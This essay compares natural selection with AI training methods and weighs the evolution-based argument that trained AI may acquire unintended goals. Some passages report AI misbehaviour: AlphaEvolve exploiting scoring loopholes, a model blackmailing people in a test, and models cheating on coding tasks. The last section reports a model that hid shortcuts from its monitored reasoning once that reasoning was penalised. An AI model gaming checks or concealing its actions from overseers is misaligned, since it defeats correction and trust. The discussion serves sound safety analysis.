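Ingo Rechenberg's original evolution strategy, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better. In modern versions, no offspring replaces the parent. The program creates many offspring by adding random noise to the parent's parameters (its adjustable numbers), scores them all, and moves the parent towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the formula:

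estimated gradient = (1/Nσ) × the sum of Rε over all offspring

N is the number of offspring, ε is the random noise in one of them, σ scales the noise, and R is that offspring's score. On average, the formula gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the score, in which each point's score is replaced by an average over the points around it.

Suppose there is one parameter, θ, and the score is −θ². The parent is at θ = 3, σ is 0.1, and two offspring have noise of +1 and −1, which puts them at 3.1 and 2.9. Their scores are −9.61 and −8.41. The program estimates the slope from these scores, without calculus, as (−9.61 + 8.41)/(2 × 0.1) = −6, which is the true slope at θ = 3.

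With many parameters, this method can improve the parent even if every offspring is worse. Suppose there are 10,000 parameters, the score is minus the squared distance from their best values, and the parent is at a distance of 1, so it scores −1. Adding noise of 0.01 to each parameter lowers the score by about 1 in almost any direction, so nearly all offspring score between −1.95 and −2.05. But those that happened to move towards the best values score slightly higher. If the program combines the noise from 30 offspring, weighting each one's by how far its score is above or below average, and moves the parent a small step in the resulting direction, the parent improves to about −0.998. A step of the same length along the best offspring's noise would gain nothing on average, because most of that noise is irrelevant and no other offspring's noise cancels it.

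In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) observed that a parent language model kept improving even though, for most of the training, all 30 of its offspring did worse than it did. Following only the best of the 30 also worked, but not as well. This is very different from a wood where dark moths spread because they survive better than pale ones.

### Tuning language models with 30 offspring

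Until recently, researchers used evolution strategies mainly on networks with at most a few million parameters, often with 10,000 or more offspring per round. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using only 30. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.)

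In tests by Qiu and colleagues, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. GRPO, a standard method that samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely, raised it by 21.4 points. When the researchers rewarded short answers instead, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for departing from the original model. Evolution strategies did not produce such strings.

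*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. Across two small models and four tasks, GRPO outperformed evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points but by 22 in one. A model trained on Countdown with evolution strategies also lost about 10 per cent of its accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense, while GRPO caused no such loss.

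The ranking reversed again in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), where evolution strategies beat GRPO on all four tasks after 300 rounds. But training a model on the tasks one after another with evolution strategies lowered its accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. Evolution strategies also moved the parameters about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did.

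Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions have no effect on the task, so the scores contain no information about them and each round adds a small random step. The expected squared distance is α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of offspring. With their settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30, 4 billion parameters and 400 rounds), the formula gives a distance of 173, which matches what they measured. Genetic drift at neutral sites also slows as the population grows.

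Ba and colleagues blame the forgetting on overfitting to small training sets, not on the distance itself. Both studies that found forgetting used 200 examples per task. They also found that GRPO improves a model's first answer more, while evolution strategies make it more likely that at least one of 16 or 32 answers is right. Which method is more accurate overall is still unclear and may depend on the settings. All these studies show that scores from a few dozen random variants can guide useful changes to billions of parameters.

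### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs, using a language model in place of random mutation (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program and code that scores new programs. The system takes a parent from a database of earlier programs and gives it to the language model, along with several other programs and their scores. The model rewrites part of the parent, and the system runs the result, scores it and adds it to the database. To maintain variety, the database uses ideas from methods that keep the best candidate of each kind and methods that divide a population into islands, much like Wright's partly isolated populations.

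Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, when the best method since 1969 had needed 49. Another program it produced assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres and recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later uses, including one that cut a Google database's unnecessary writes to storage by 20 per cent.

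Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied the system to 67 problems. They usually evolved programs that search for a solution within a time limit, starting from the best solution found so far. Programs that searched broadly tended to do well early on, and those that made fine adjustments did well later. The system also exploited loopholes in the scoring code, as Weimer's sorting program had. For example, a condition might have to hold everywhere, but the code checked it only at certain points.

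### How much selection contributes

These systems combine selection with a language model that already encodes a great deal about programming and mathematics. To find out what evolution adds, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time. Results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. But this change removed both the preference for high-scoring programs and the chance to build on earlier ones, so the test doesn't show how much selection alone contributes.

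Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, removed only the preference for higher-scoring programs. Their method shows the language model a random sample of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores, and picks the best at the end. With $20 to spend per problem, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems. Asking the model for unrelated programs and keeping the best matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and a larger budget might favour selection more. There is some evidence on the other side. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that, on a circle-packing problem, a basic evolutionary method needed more than twice as many evaluations as a more elaborate one to reach the same result.

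Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such systems, with 100 rounds per run. On mathematical problems, typically only six steps separated the starting program from the best one, so most rounds explored branches that did not lead to the best program. About 30 per cent of the lines of code the language models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common change was adjusting a number, but bringing in outside software or changing the program's structure was more likely to raise the score.

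They then took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard tuning method. After 24 trials, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. So late in a run on a mathematical problem, selection often does little that standard tuning could not.

Evolution added even less in a test reported in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). They used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to improve a program that predicts the properties of molecules. A hundred rounds raised the program's score only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program was a direct offspring of the original. The score reached 0.815 when they added a step that searches the scientific literature for ideas, in a system they call DeepEvolve. This is one problem, but it suggests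 that progress was limited by a lack of good variants rather than by a lack of selection among them.

People also contribute by choosing how to set up the problem. On one of the nine problems, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the mathematical formulation, and every method they tested then improved the known bound by about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had. Georgiev and colleagues found that just telling AlphaEvolve that a better solution of a certain size existed led it to find one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

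Unlike mutation in nature, variation in these systems is therefore not blind. Georgiev and colleagues write that the changes are "not random character flips", because the language model takes into account how the parent program works and the user's advice. A proposal can be good before any selection occurs, so AlphaEvolve's successes are weak evidence of what selection could achieve with random mutations. Selection still matters because language models also propose programs that look plausible but do not work, and the system identifies these by running them.

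## The mathematics shared by selection and machine learning

Evolution strategies use sampling to estimate the gradient that gradient descent calculates. Several researchers have argued that natural selection itself has the same mathematical form as the methods that train neural networks. Part of this similarity follows from how the terms are defined, so it holds for any population. The more informative results depend on assumptions, usually asexual reproduction and a fitness function given in advance.

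### Fitness and likelihood

Suppose the moths in the sooty wood were asexual and 10 per cent of them were dark. If 60 per cent of dark moths and 40 per cent of pale ones survive, dark moths make up 0.06/0.42, or 14.3 per cent, of the survivors. Now suppose that 10 per cent of the coins in a bag land heads 60 per cent of the time and the rest 40 per cent. Someone draws a coin, tosses it once and gets heads. The probability that this coin favours heads is also 0.06/0.42. Both calculations use the same rule:

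new share = old share × w/w̄

This is the replicator equation when applied to the moths, where w is a type's fitness and w̄ is mean fitness. It is also Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence, when applied to the coins. A share is then the probability of a hypothesis, and w is its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. One generation of selection corresponds to one observation. Ten heads in a row would raise the probability to 86 per cent, and ten generations in the wood would raise the share of dark moths to the same level.

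The match is exact, but it leaves out a lot of biology. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among existing hypotheses, so it has no counterpart to mutation. Fitness often depends on how common a type is, whereas a likelihood does not depend on the probability assigned to its hypothesis. In sexual species, mating also breaks up the genotypes that selection has just favoured. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* treats this as a loss of information, because only the information in gene frequencies reaches the next generation.

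### Frank's law

A broader comparison comes from Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The law is:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or parameter. The metric determines how far a given force moves each one. Bias covers systematic changes that the force does not cause directly, and noise covers random changes.

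In machine learning, performance is usually minus the loss, a measure of the network's errors on a set of data. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same step size. Adam, a widely used training method, divides each parameter's slope by the typical size of that parameter's recent slopes and adds momentum, a running average of earlier slopes. If two parameters have had steady slopes of 100 and 1 and the step size is 0.001, plain gradient descent moves them by 0.1 and 0.001, while Adam moves both by about 0.001.

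| | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of traits in the population | Slope of relative fitness on each trait | Consistent differences between parents and offspring | Genetic drift |
| Plain gradient descent | One step size for all parameters | Slope of performance | None | None, if each step uses all the data |
| Adam | Step size divided by the typical size of recent slopes | Current slope of performance | Momentum | Random choice of data for each step |

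Without bias and noise, the table's row for natural selection is Lande's equation. An engineer can choose a metric that suits the problem, but a population has to use the variation it has. Strong selection also uses up that variation, which slows further change in the same direction until mutation restores the variation.

Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change", not an empirical hypothesis. Like the Price equation, from which he derives it, it fits populations that are getting worse as well as ones that are improving. In the selfish population, half the individuals were selfish, so the metric, the variance in selfishness, was 0.25. The force, the slope of relative fitness, was 0.2/1.6, or 0.125. Their product, 0.03125, is exactly the rise in the selfish share, yet mean fitness fell. Whether two processes that fit the equation behave alike depends on what determines the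 four terms in each case.

### Random mutations that follow a gradient

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves a result that depends on specific assumptions. The method uses a single network and a fixed loss. At each step, the program adds a small random number to each parameter. It keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep changes that raise the loss.

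Suppose there is one parameter, the loss has a slope of 2, β is 1, and mutations of +0.1 and −0.1 are equally likely. The program always accepts the downhill mutation and accepts the uphill one 82 per cent of the time. On average, the parameter moves downhill by about 0.009 per step. If the slope is 4, it moves by about 0.016. The average move is roughly proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent, and the proportionality becomes exact as mutations shrink towards zero. If the program rejects every uphill mutation, the average path still follows the gradient, but the length of a step no longer depends on the slope.

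In a test on a network with 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs of this method gave almost the same network as gradient descent. Single runs can be much noisier. In another test, which accepted some uphill mutations, individual runs barely resembled the path of gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs followed it. A species evolves only once, so a result about averages is less informative about its actual history. The correspondence also fails when mutations are large.

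The acceptance rule comes from physics. In the long run, the program visits each set of parameters with a probability proportional to e^(−βU). If the loss U is minus the logarithm of fitness and β is 2N, this is the formula that Sella and Hirsh derived for populations under drift.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from a population genetics model by John Gillespie and H. Allen Orr. In the model, organisms have one copy of each gene, selection is strong, and mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. The corresponding algorithm tries many random changes of limited size and keeps the best. On a smooth landscape with a gradient, its average step approaches that of gradient descent as the changes shrink and the number of trials grows without limit.

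Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random step points within a given angle of the gradient. For an angle of 45 degrees, the chance is one in four with two parameters, about one in 134 with ten, and about one in 14 quadrillion with 100. A step can be an improvement without pointing near the gradient, and about half of all tiny random steps are improvements. But a population of realistic size, unlike one that grows without limit, will rarely find the steepest route by picking the best of its mutants.

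### Training methods as simulations of evolution

Both results concern simple forms of gradient descent. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, extends the connection to more advanced methods. Grimmer also criticizes Frank's law because it divides algorithms into parts without showing which evolutionary process could carry them out, and in particular because Frank adds the noise term without deriving it from genetic drift.

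Grimmer's model makes these assumptions:

- Reproduction is asexual.
- The modeller supplies the fitness function. It may change between generations, but does not depend on how common each type is.
- Traits vary continuously, and mutations scatter offspring around their parents equally in all directions.
- The population is so large that its evolution as a whole involves no chance.

The simulation follows one group of relatives within this population. The group's average moves by its variance times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as the step size. Mutation makes the group more varied each generation. To keep it compact, the modeller picks a smaller group from within it at random and follows that one instead. The new group's average differs by chance from the old one's, and this difference is the genetic drift in the simulation. When selection changes the variance only slightly,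 the amount of noise must be:

variance of the noise = variance added by mutation − increase in the group's variance

Suppose mutation adds 0.01 to the group's variance each generation, and the variance is now 0.10. Keeping it at 0.10 requires noise with a variance of 0.01, and reducing it to 0.08 requires noise with a variance of 0.03. The variance cannot rise above 0.11 in one generation, because mutation adds only 0.01. An engineer who wants the step size to shrink during training therefore has to add more noise than one who keeps it constant.

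With this noise, gradient descent and many methods that use a different step size in each direction become simulations of asexual evolution, some after a small change in timing. The division into groups is exact, meaning that simulating every group and weighting each by its accumulated fitness would reproduce the evolution of the whole population. The formula for each group's movement is an approximation that requires the group to be narrow compared with the bends in the landscape.

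Adam does not qualify, because of its momentum. With a typical setting, if the slope suddenly drops to zero, Adam's next step is still about 90 per cent as long as its last, whereas a population on flat ground moves only by drift. Grimmer therefore uses the record of past slopes to stretch the group's variance in directions that worked before. This strengthens the response to present selection but produces no movement without it. On a standard test problem with a narrow, curving ridge, both Adam and the altered version climbed the ridge, while noisy gradient descent wandered almost at random.

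This doesn't mean that wild populations evolve as efficiently as Adam trains networks. The modeller chooses which groups to follow, and for almost any path, an unlimited population contains a lineage that takes it. A finite population may never contain the lineage that a fast simulation traces.

### What selection can learn

The results so far concern how selection moves populations on a given landscape. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asks which complex behaviours selection can produce in realistic populations and lengths of time. An organism faces many yes-or-no conditions and has a rule for when to act. The ideal rule gives the best response to each set of conditions. Mutation produces variants of the organism's rule, and selection favours those with better average performance. A class of rules is evolvable if populations can get close to any ideal rule in the class and the numbers of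 generations, variants and trials needed don't grow too fast as the number of conditions increases.

Valiant proved that rules such as "act if A, C and F all hold" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally likely. Selection can assemble such a rule piece by piece, because a partly correct rule does better than a less correct one.

Parity rules are not evolvable under the same conditions. An example is "act if an odd number of these 20 conditions hold", where the 20 come from a list of 50. If that is the correct rule, any other parity rule gives the right answer exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one condition. The roughly 10¹⁵ wrong parity rules therefore all have the same score. Yet a learner who sees individual cases with their correct answers can treat each case as an equation, and usually needs only about 60 cases to identify the rule. Everything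 evolvable in Valiant's sense is learnable from examples, but the reverse is false. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who simulated Valiant's model with six classes of rule, describe it as still largely untested by experiment.

### Sex as a multiplicative-weights algorithm

The results of Whitelam, Kucharavy and Grimmer leave out recombination. *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2012) includes it and connects selection with a different algorithm, called multiplicative weights. For example, an investor using this algorithm might divide money among ten advisers. After each day, the investor multiplies each adviser's share by 1 plus a small constant times that adviser's result, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

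In a sexual population, according to Chastain and colleagues, each gene behaves like such an investor and its alleles are the advisers. All the genes receive the same payoff, which is the fitness of the organism they are in. An allele's frequency changes as follows:

new frequency = old frequency × (1 + s × the allele's average payoff)/(1 + s × the mean payoff)

Here s is the strength of selection, and a payoff is the amount by which fitness differs from 1, divided by s. The average is over all the partners with which the allele occurs, and Chastain and colleagues call this average the allele's mixability. The proof assumes that selection is weak, the population is infinite, mating is random, organisms have one copy of each gene, genes are inherited independently, and there is no mutation.

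Suppose genotype AB has a fitness of 1.02, ab has 1.01, and Ab and aB have 0.98. If A and B each start at 20 per cent and combine at random, 4 per cent of organisms are AB. AB would take over in an asexual population, but in a sexual one A usually occurs with b, so its average fitness is 0.988, compared with 1.004 for a. B is at the same disadvantage to b, so the population ends up as ab.

What the connection proves about optimization is less clear. Chastain and colleagues present a new proof that the frequencies converge, a result others had already shown under weak selection. *Game changing mutation* objects that they establish neither this convergence nor a steady rise in fitness. *Making the most of potential* points out that if the algorithm's constant grows without limit, the 1 in its formula no longer matters and the rule becomes the replicator equation, the same equation that describes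 the moths and the coins.

### Differences that remain

Gradient descent uses far more information at each step than selection does. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate a gradient, works backwards through a network from its errors and finds a separate slope for every parameter, with a few times the computation needed to score the network once. Selection uses only the survival and reproduction of whole organisms. A random change to 7,489 parameters has on average about 0.9 per cent of its length along the gradient, and a random change to a billion parameters has about 0.0025 per cent. However, selection doesn't need slopes, so it also works where a small change alters performance abruptly.

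The two processes also assign credit differently. In an asexual population, selection favors or disfavors whole genomes. Recombination keeps moving an allele into new genomes, so its long-term success depends on its average effect across them. A gradient instead gives the effect of changing one parameter while the others keep their current values. An allele that is excellent in one rare combination can therefore lose in a sexual population, as A did, whereas a gradient method that started from AB would keep it.

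Finally, the comparisons with gradient descent assume a loss or fitness function that the process itself does not alter. In ordinary training, changing a network's parameters does not change the data or how the engineer measures errors. Under frequency dependence, however, each change in a population can alter which types are fittest. Gradient descent on a fixed loss cannot cycle if its steps are small and free of noise, because the loss would have to fall at every step and still return to its starting value. The toxin-producing, resistant and sensitive strains of *E. coli* can replace one another in a cycle, so their evolution cannot be a steady descent on any fixed loss.

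## The argument from evolution to AI training

One argument compares the goals of the humans and AIs that natural selection and gradient descent produce, and is separate from comparisons of how the two processes find better options. According to this argument, evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness, yet humans want other things, as their use of contraception shows, so an AI trained on one objective may also come to want something else. Critics have disputed every step, and some versions of the argument depend on natural selection being an optimizer.

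### From taste buds to neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky published an early version of the first half in 2007, in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who hold that organisms carry out behaviours that served their ancestors and do not work out what would maximize their own fitness. Yudkowsky's example is the taste for sugar and fat. Both were scarce fifty thousand years ago, and people who liked them ate better and left more descendants. They are now cheap enough to be harmful, but people like them as much as ever. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a screwdriver, which does not change shape when someone tries it on the wrong kind of screw. Unlike taste buds, though, a screwdriver has a designer, and its purpose is in that designer's mind.

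Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), whose definition of an optimizer Abram Demski found too narrow. They call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. Training might produce a mesa-optimizer unintentionally, and its objective might differ from the one the developers used to train it. They call this possible mismatch the inner alignment problem.

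*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the problem can arise in any flexible model because the two objectives only have to agree on the training data. If every dog in the training pictures is white and no cat is, a network can score perfectly by sorting the animals by colour. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and wrote that the problem is not a concern if advanced models are very unlikely to be mesa-optimizers.

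Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one chapter uses evolution to argue against the intuitive idea that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI's preferences to be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

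At its strongest, the argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection kept heritable traits that raised reproduction in the places where human ancestors lived.
2. These traits included drives for food, sex, status and the care of children. Each tended to lead to reproduction there, but none was a wish to spread one's genes, which nobody had heard of.
3. People later gained options that their ancestors lacked, such as reliable contraception, and used them to satisfy some drives without reproducing. Learning how evolution works did not change what they wanted.
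4. Training keeps parameters that score well on the training tasks, and many different goals could lead to the same scores.
5. An AI may therefore do well in training because of a goal that its developers did not intend, and the difference may show only when the AI has options that it lacked in training.

The argument concludes that an AI's goals may differ from what it was trained for. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that the goals will almost certainly be so different that the AI will kill everyone in pursuing them. Kaj Sotala, a critic of the argument, accepts the weaker claim but rejects the stronger one.

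### Whether evolution had one objective

Sotala mainly objects to the claim that evolution optimized humans for fitness. He thinks fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not what selection favours.

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths owns 100 moths. Of these, 36 have two copies of an allele for pale colour, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two copies breed, along with 36 of those with one and 8 of those with none. The allele's frequency rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. Ninety per cent of its copies are in moths that breed, compared with 65 per cent for the alternative allele, so it has the higher fitness. But the breeder wants pale moths, and it would be odd to say that he or she is optimizing for fitness. The fitnesses reflect how strictly the breeder chooses, and the equations are the same if birds determine which moths breed.

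The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Selection favours dark moths when there is soot, then pale ones when the air becomes cleaner. Where fitness depends on what others do, selection can lower the population's mean fitness. An engineer who trains a network to classify pictures does not keep reversing the criterion. Sotala therefore compares human motives with the particular traits that selection favoured. Selection favoured caring for one's children, and most people still do. If this comparison is right, that persistence is weak evidence that an AI trained to care about people would continue to care about them.

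The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that most of these facts are correct but do not undermine the analogy. AlphaGo learned Go partly by playing against itself. A tactic that beats weak versions of such a program may stop working once later versions learn to defend against it, but the criterion is still winning. Gao also distinguishes the breeder from the birds. A breeder could choose a colour at random and then make moths of that colour the fittest, whereas in the wild the environment determines which colour survives best, and that colour spreads. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to being the criterion than any colour is.

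Gao adds that a drive can stay the same while the behaviour it produces changes abruptly. Curiosity once led people to find out which plants were edible and now leads them to launch rockets. Sotala accepts this but doubts that it breaks with the original values. People in the distant past would have understood a story about heroes who rid the world of a disease, even if they could not have followed the method.

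Sotala is right that the usual first premise is false if it means that selection steadily raised some fixed quantity. But the first of the five steps requires only that variants persisted because of their effects on reproduction, which is part of what "natural selection" means.

### The genome and the brain

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to the comparison between a trained network and an evolved human. "Sharp left turn" is a name for a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Selection acted on genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and innate rewards, and each brain then did its own learning. A brain that updates twice per second would make about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection would make one small adjustment to the population's genomes.

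No modern person has lived in the ancestral environment, but the argument from evolution treats modern people as if someone had trained them there and then moved them to a new one. Pope describes ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs, with similar learning rules and different data. So a child who grows up near an ice-cream shop and wants ice cream is not an example of a trained mind behaving differently in new surroundings.

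Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that selection can influence behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. The human genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits, whereas a large language model may have 500 billion parameters. They think that learning within a lifetime is a better comparison for AI training, and that its results are fairly predictable. For example, someone who grows up where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will probably think so too.

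The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, replies that humans are the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence. He grants that selection and gradient descent differ, but does not think the differences matter. His reply does not answer Pope, who thinks one of the differences explains why humans turned out as they did.

Learning within a lifetime offers a better reply, because it also leaves a gap between what a process rewards and what the learner ends up wanting. Innate rewards such as sweetness and approval help to train a child's brain, yet adults may come to care about honesty or chess for its own sake. This gap looks easier to predict than the one in evolution, which counts against the book's stronger claim.

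Pope uses the same facts to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass on even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers do not discard learning on that scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect a jump in AI from the same cause. He still thinks AI could improve very fast if AIs speed up AI research or gather their own training data.

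### How far humans have departed from fitness

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that humans have not failed by evolution's standard. Cannell estimates that our species has been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured roughly by the number of copies of its genes. If intelligent minds tended to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of earlier civilizations that had died out, but there are none. Cannell admits that observers could exist only where their own species had survived, so human survival alone proves little.

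Others replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to total numbers. A gene that helps its carriers but harms the species will spread, like selfishness in the discussion of Fisher's theorem, even if it drives the species to extinction. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans have done well by any reasonable measure.

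Soares argues from people's motives rather than from numbers. He imagines an offer to remove someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery and replace it with a calculation that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. A person who cared only about inclusive fitness would accept, and would also agree to be killed and replaced by a being that spread their genes as effectively as possible. Hardly anyone would take either offer. In real life, some sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort, yet very few men try to do the same.

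Soares agrees that people love their children, but doubts that they care about their children's genes. He thinks most parents would love their children just as much if the children could move into computers and leave their DNA behind. A critic writing in 2026 responds that this confuses genes with the molecules that carry them, since an animal that made spare copies of its DNA in every cell would be no fitter. Selection favours passing on traits, the critic argues, so parents who want their children to resemble them want something closer to fitness than Soares suggests.

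Contraception may also be a poor example. Sotala points out that people limited their families long before contraception was reliable. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, one study recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. On this account, people have always weighed children against other things, and modern conditions have only changed the trade-off. One of Sotala's critics objects that infanticide is no substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is so dangerous and takes so much energy.

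Cannell and Soares mostly answer different questions. Soares is right that people do not aim at fitness, which is all the argument's third step requires, but Cannell is also right that the human population has grown enormously. Soares expects the gap between people's aims and fitness to widen as technology offers more choices. That forecast may prove correct, but human history so far does not include the catastrophe that the strong conclusion predicts for AI.

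### Selective breeding as a better comparison

AI developers choose the training data and the scores, so several critics prefer to compare training with selective breeding. People bred dogs to behave well around humans, and most breeds seldom attack anyone unprovoked. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that careful breeding for friendliness would plausibly keep working until the animals or people were far more capable than any human today. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that, unlike AI training, human evolution had no engineer who could pause it to test the results and make changes.

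The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* answers with cases in which selective breeding went wrong. When people selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. When people selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer, because a hen could improve her rank this way without laying more eggs herself.

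The optimist in the dialogue says that such results surprise only breeders who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting for. She also thinks trainers have far more control than breeders, because a breeder can only accept or reject a whole animal, while a language model learns from billions of examples of the right output. She thinks that even aliens watching early humans could have guessed that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun, not allele frequencies. The pessimist agrees that sensible aliens could have guessed this, but he thinks they could also predict what today's language models will care about, and that it would be things humans have no words for.

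Breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is in one important respect, because somebody sets the criterion. That removes Sotala's objection about shifting targets, but the hens show that a deliberate criterion can still have unintended results. Dog breeding succeeded when owners could watch their animals and decide which ones to breed. No breed of dog has gained the power to stop its owners from doing this, so dogs do not test the argument's last step. One supporter of the comparison concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners they liked better.

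### What depends on evolution being an optimizer

The 2026 critic rejects almost all of the evolution argument but accepts one very weak version of it. If a process picks things that meet some criterion, and one of those things has goals, its goals need not be to meet that criterion as well as possible. Humans are an example. This version would be true even if natural selection optimized nothing, because it requires only a criterion for what persists and a mind that wants something else.

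Claims about how large the difference will be need much more.

| Conclusion about AI | What it requires of evolution |
|---|---|
| A model's goal can differ from the criterion used in training | Selection produced minds that want things other than reproduction |
| The difference will probably be extreme, because it was in humans | Evolution had one objective from which to measure the difference, and it shaped human goals in much the way that training shapes a model's |
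| The difference will probably be harmless, because humans have flourished | The same, with the number of humans or of their genes as the objective |

Humans have been extremely successful if success is measured by the number of people alive, but nearly everyone has far fewer descendants than they could have if they tried. Biologists have no general reason to treat either number as the one that selection maximizes, so Cannell's optimism and the book's pessimism share a weakness. Both also assume that one species' history indicates what usually happens.

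The modest conclusion does not require evidence from evolution. Suppose developers train a program to find cheese in a maze, and in every training maze the cheese is in the upper right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" then earn the same score in training, so the scores do not favor either rule. Which rule the program learns depends on its design, its starting parameters and the details of the training method.

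### Evidence from trained models

Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported this experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). When they moved the cheese, the program often went to the corner anyway. They call this goal misgeneralization, while some critics of the evolution argument call it consistency, since the program kept doing what training had reinforced. Both descriptions are accurate. No one could have predicted the result from the score alone, but someone who had looked at the training mazes might have.

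Evidence about large language models is harder to interpret. In an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think show alien drives, including a model that blackmailed people in a test, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that such behaviour is rare and recognizably human. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

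The colleague, however, did not learn to bake under a process that rewarded looking harmless. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives an example of what such a process can do. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The penalty targeted what the model wrote, much as Charles Ofria's test removed only the programs that copied themselves quickly while he was testing them. The result shows that a model's account of its own behaviour can improve in training while the behaviour itself does not, though it does not reveal what the model wanted, if it wanted anything.

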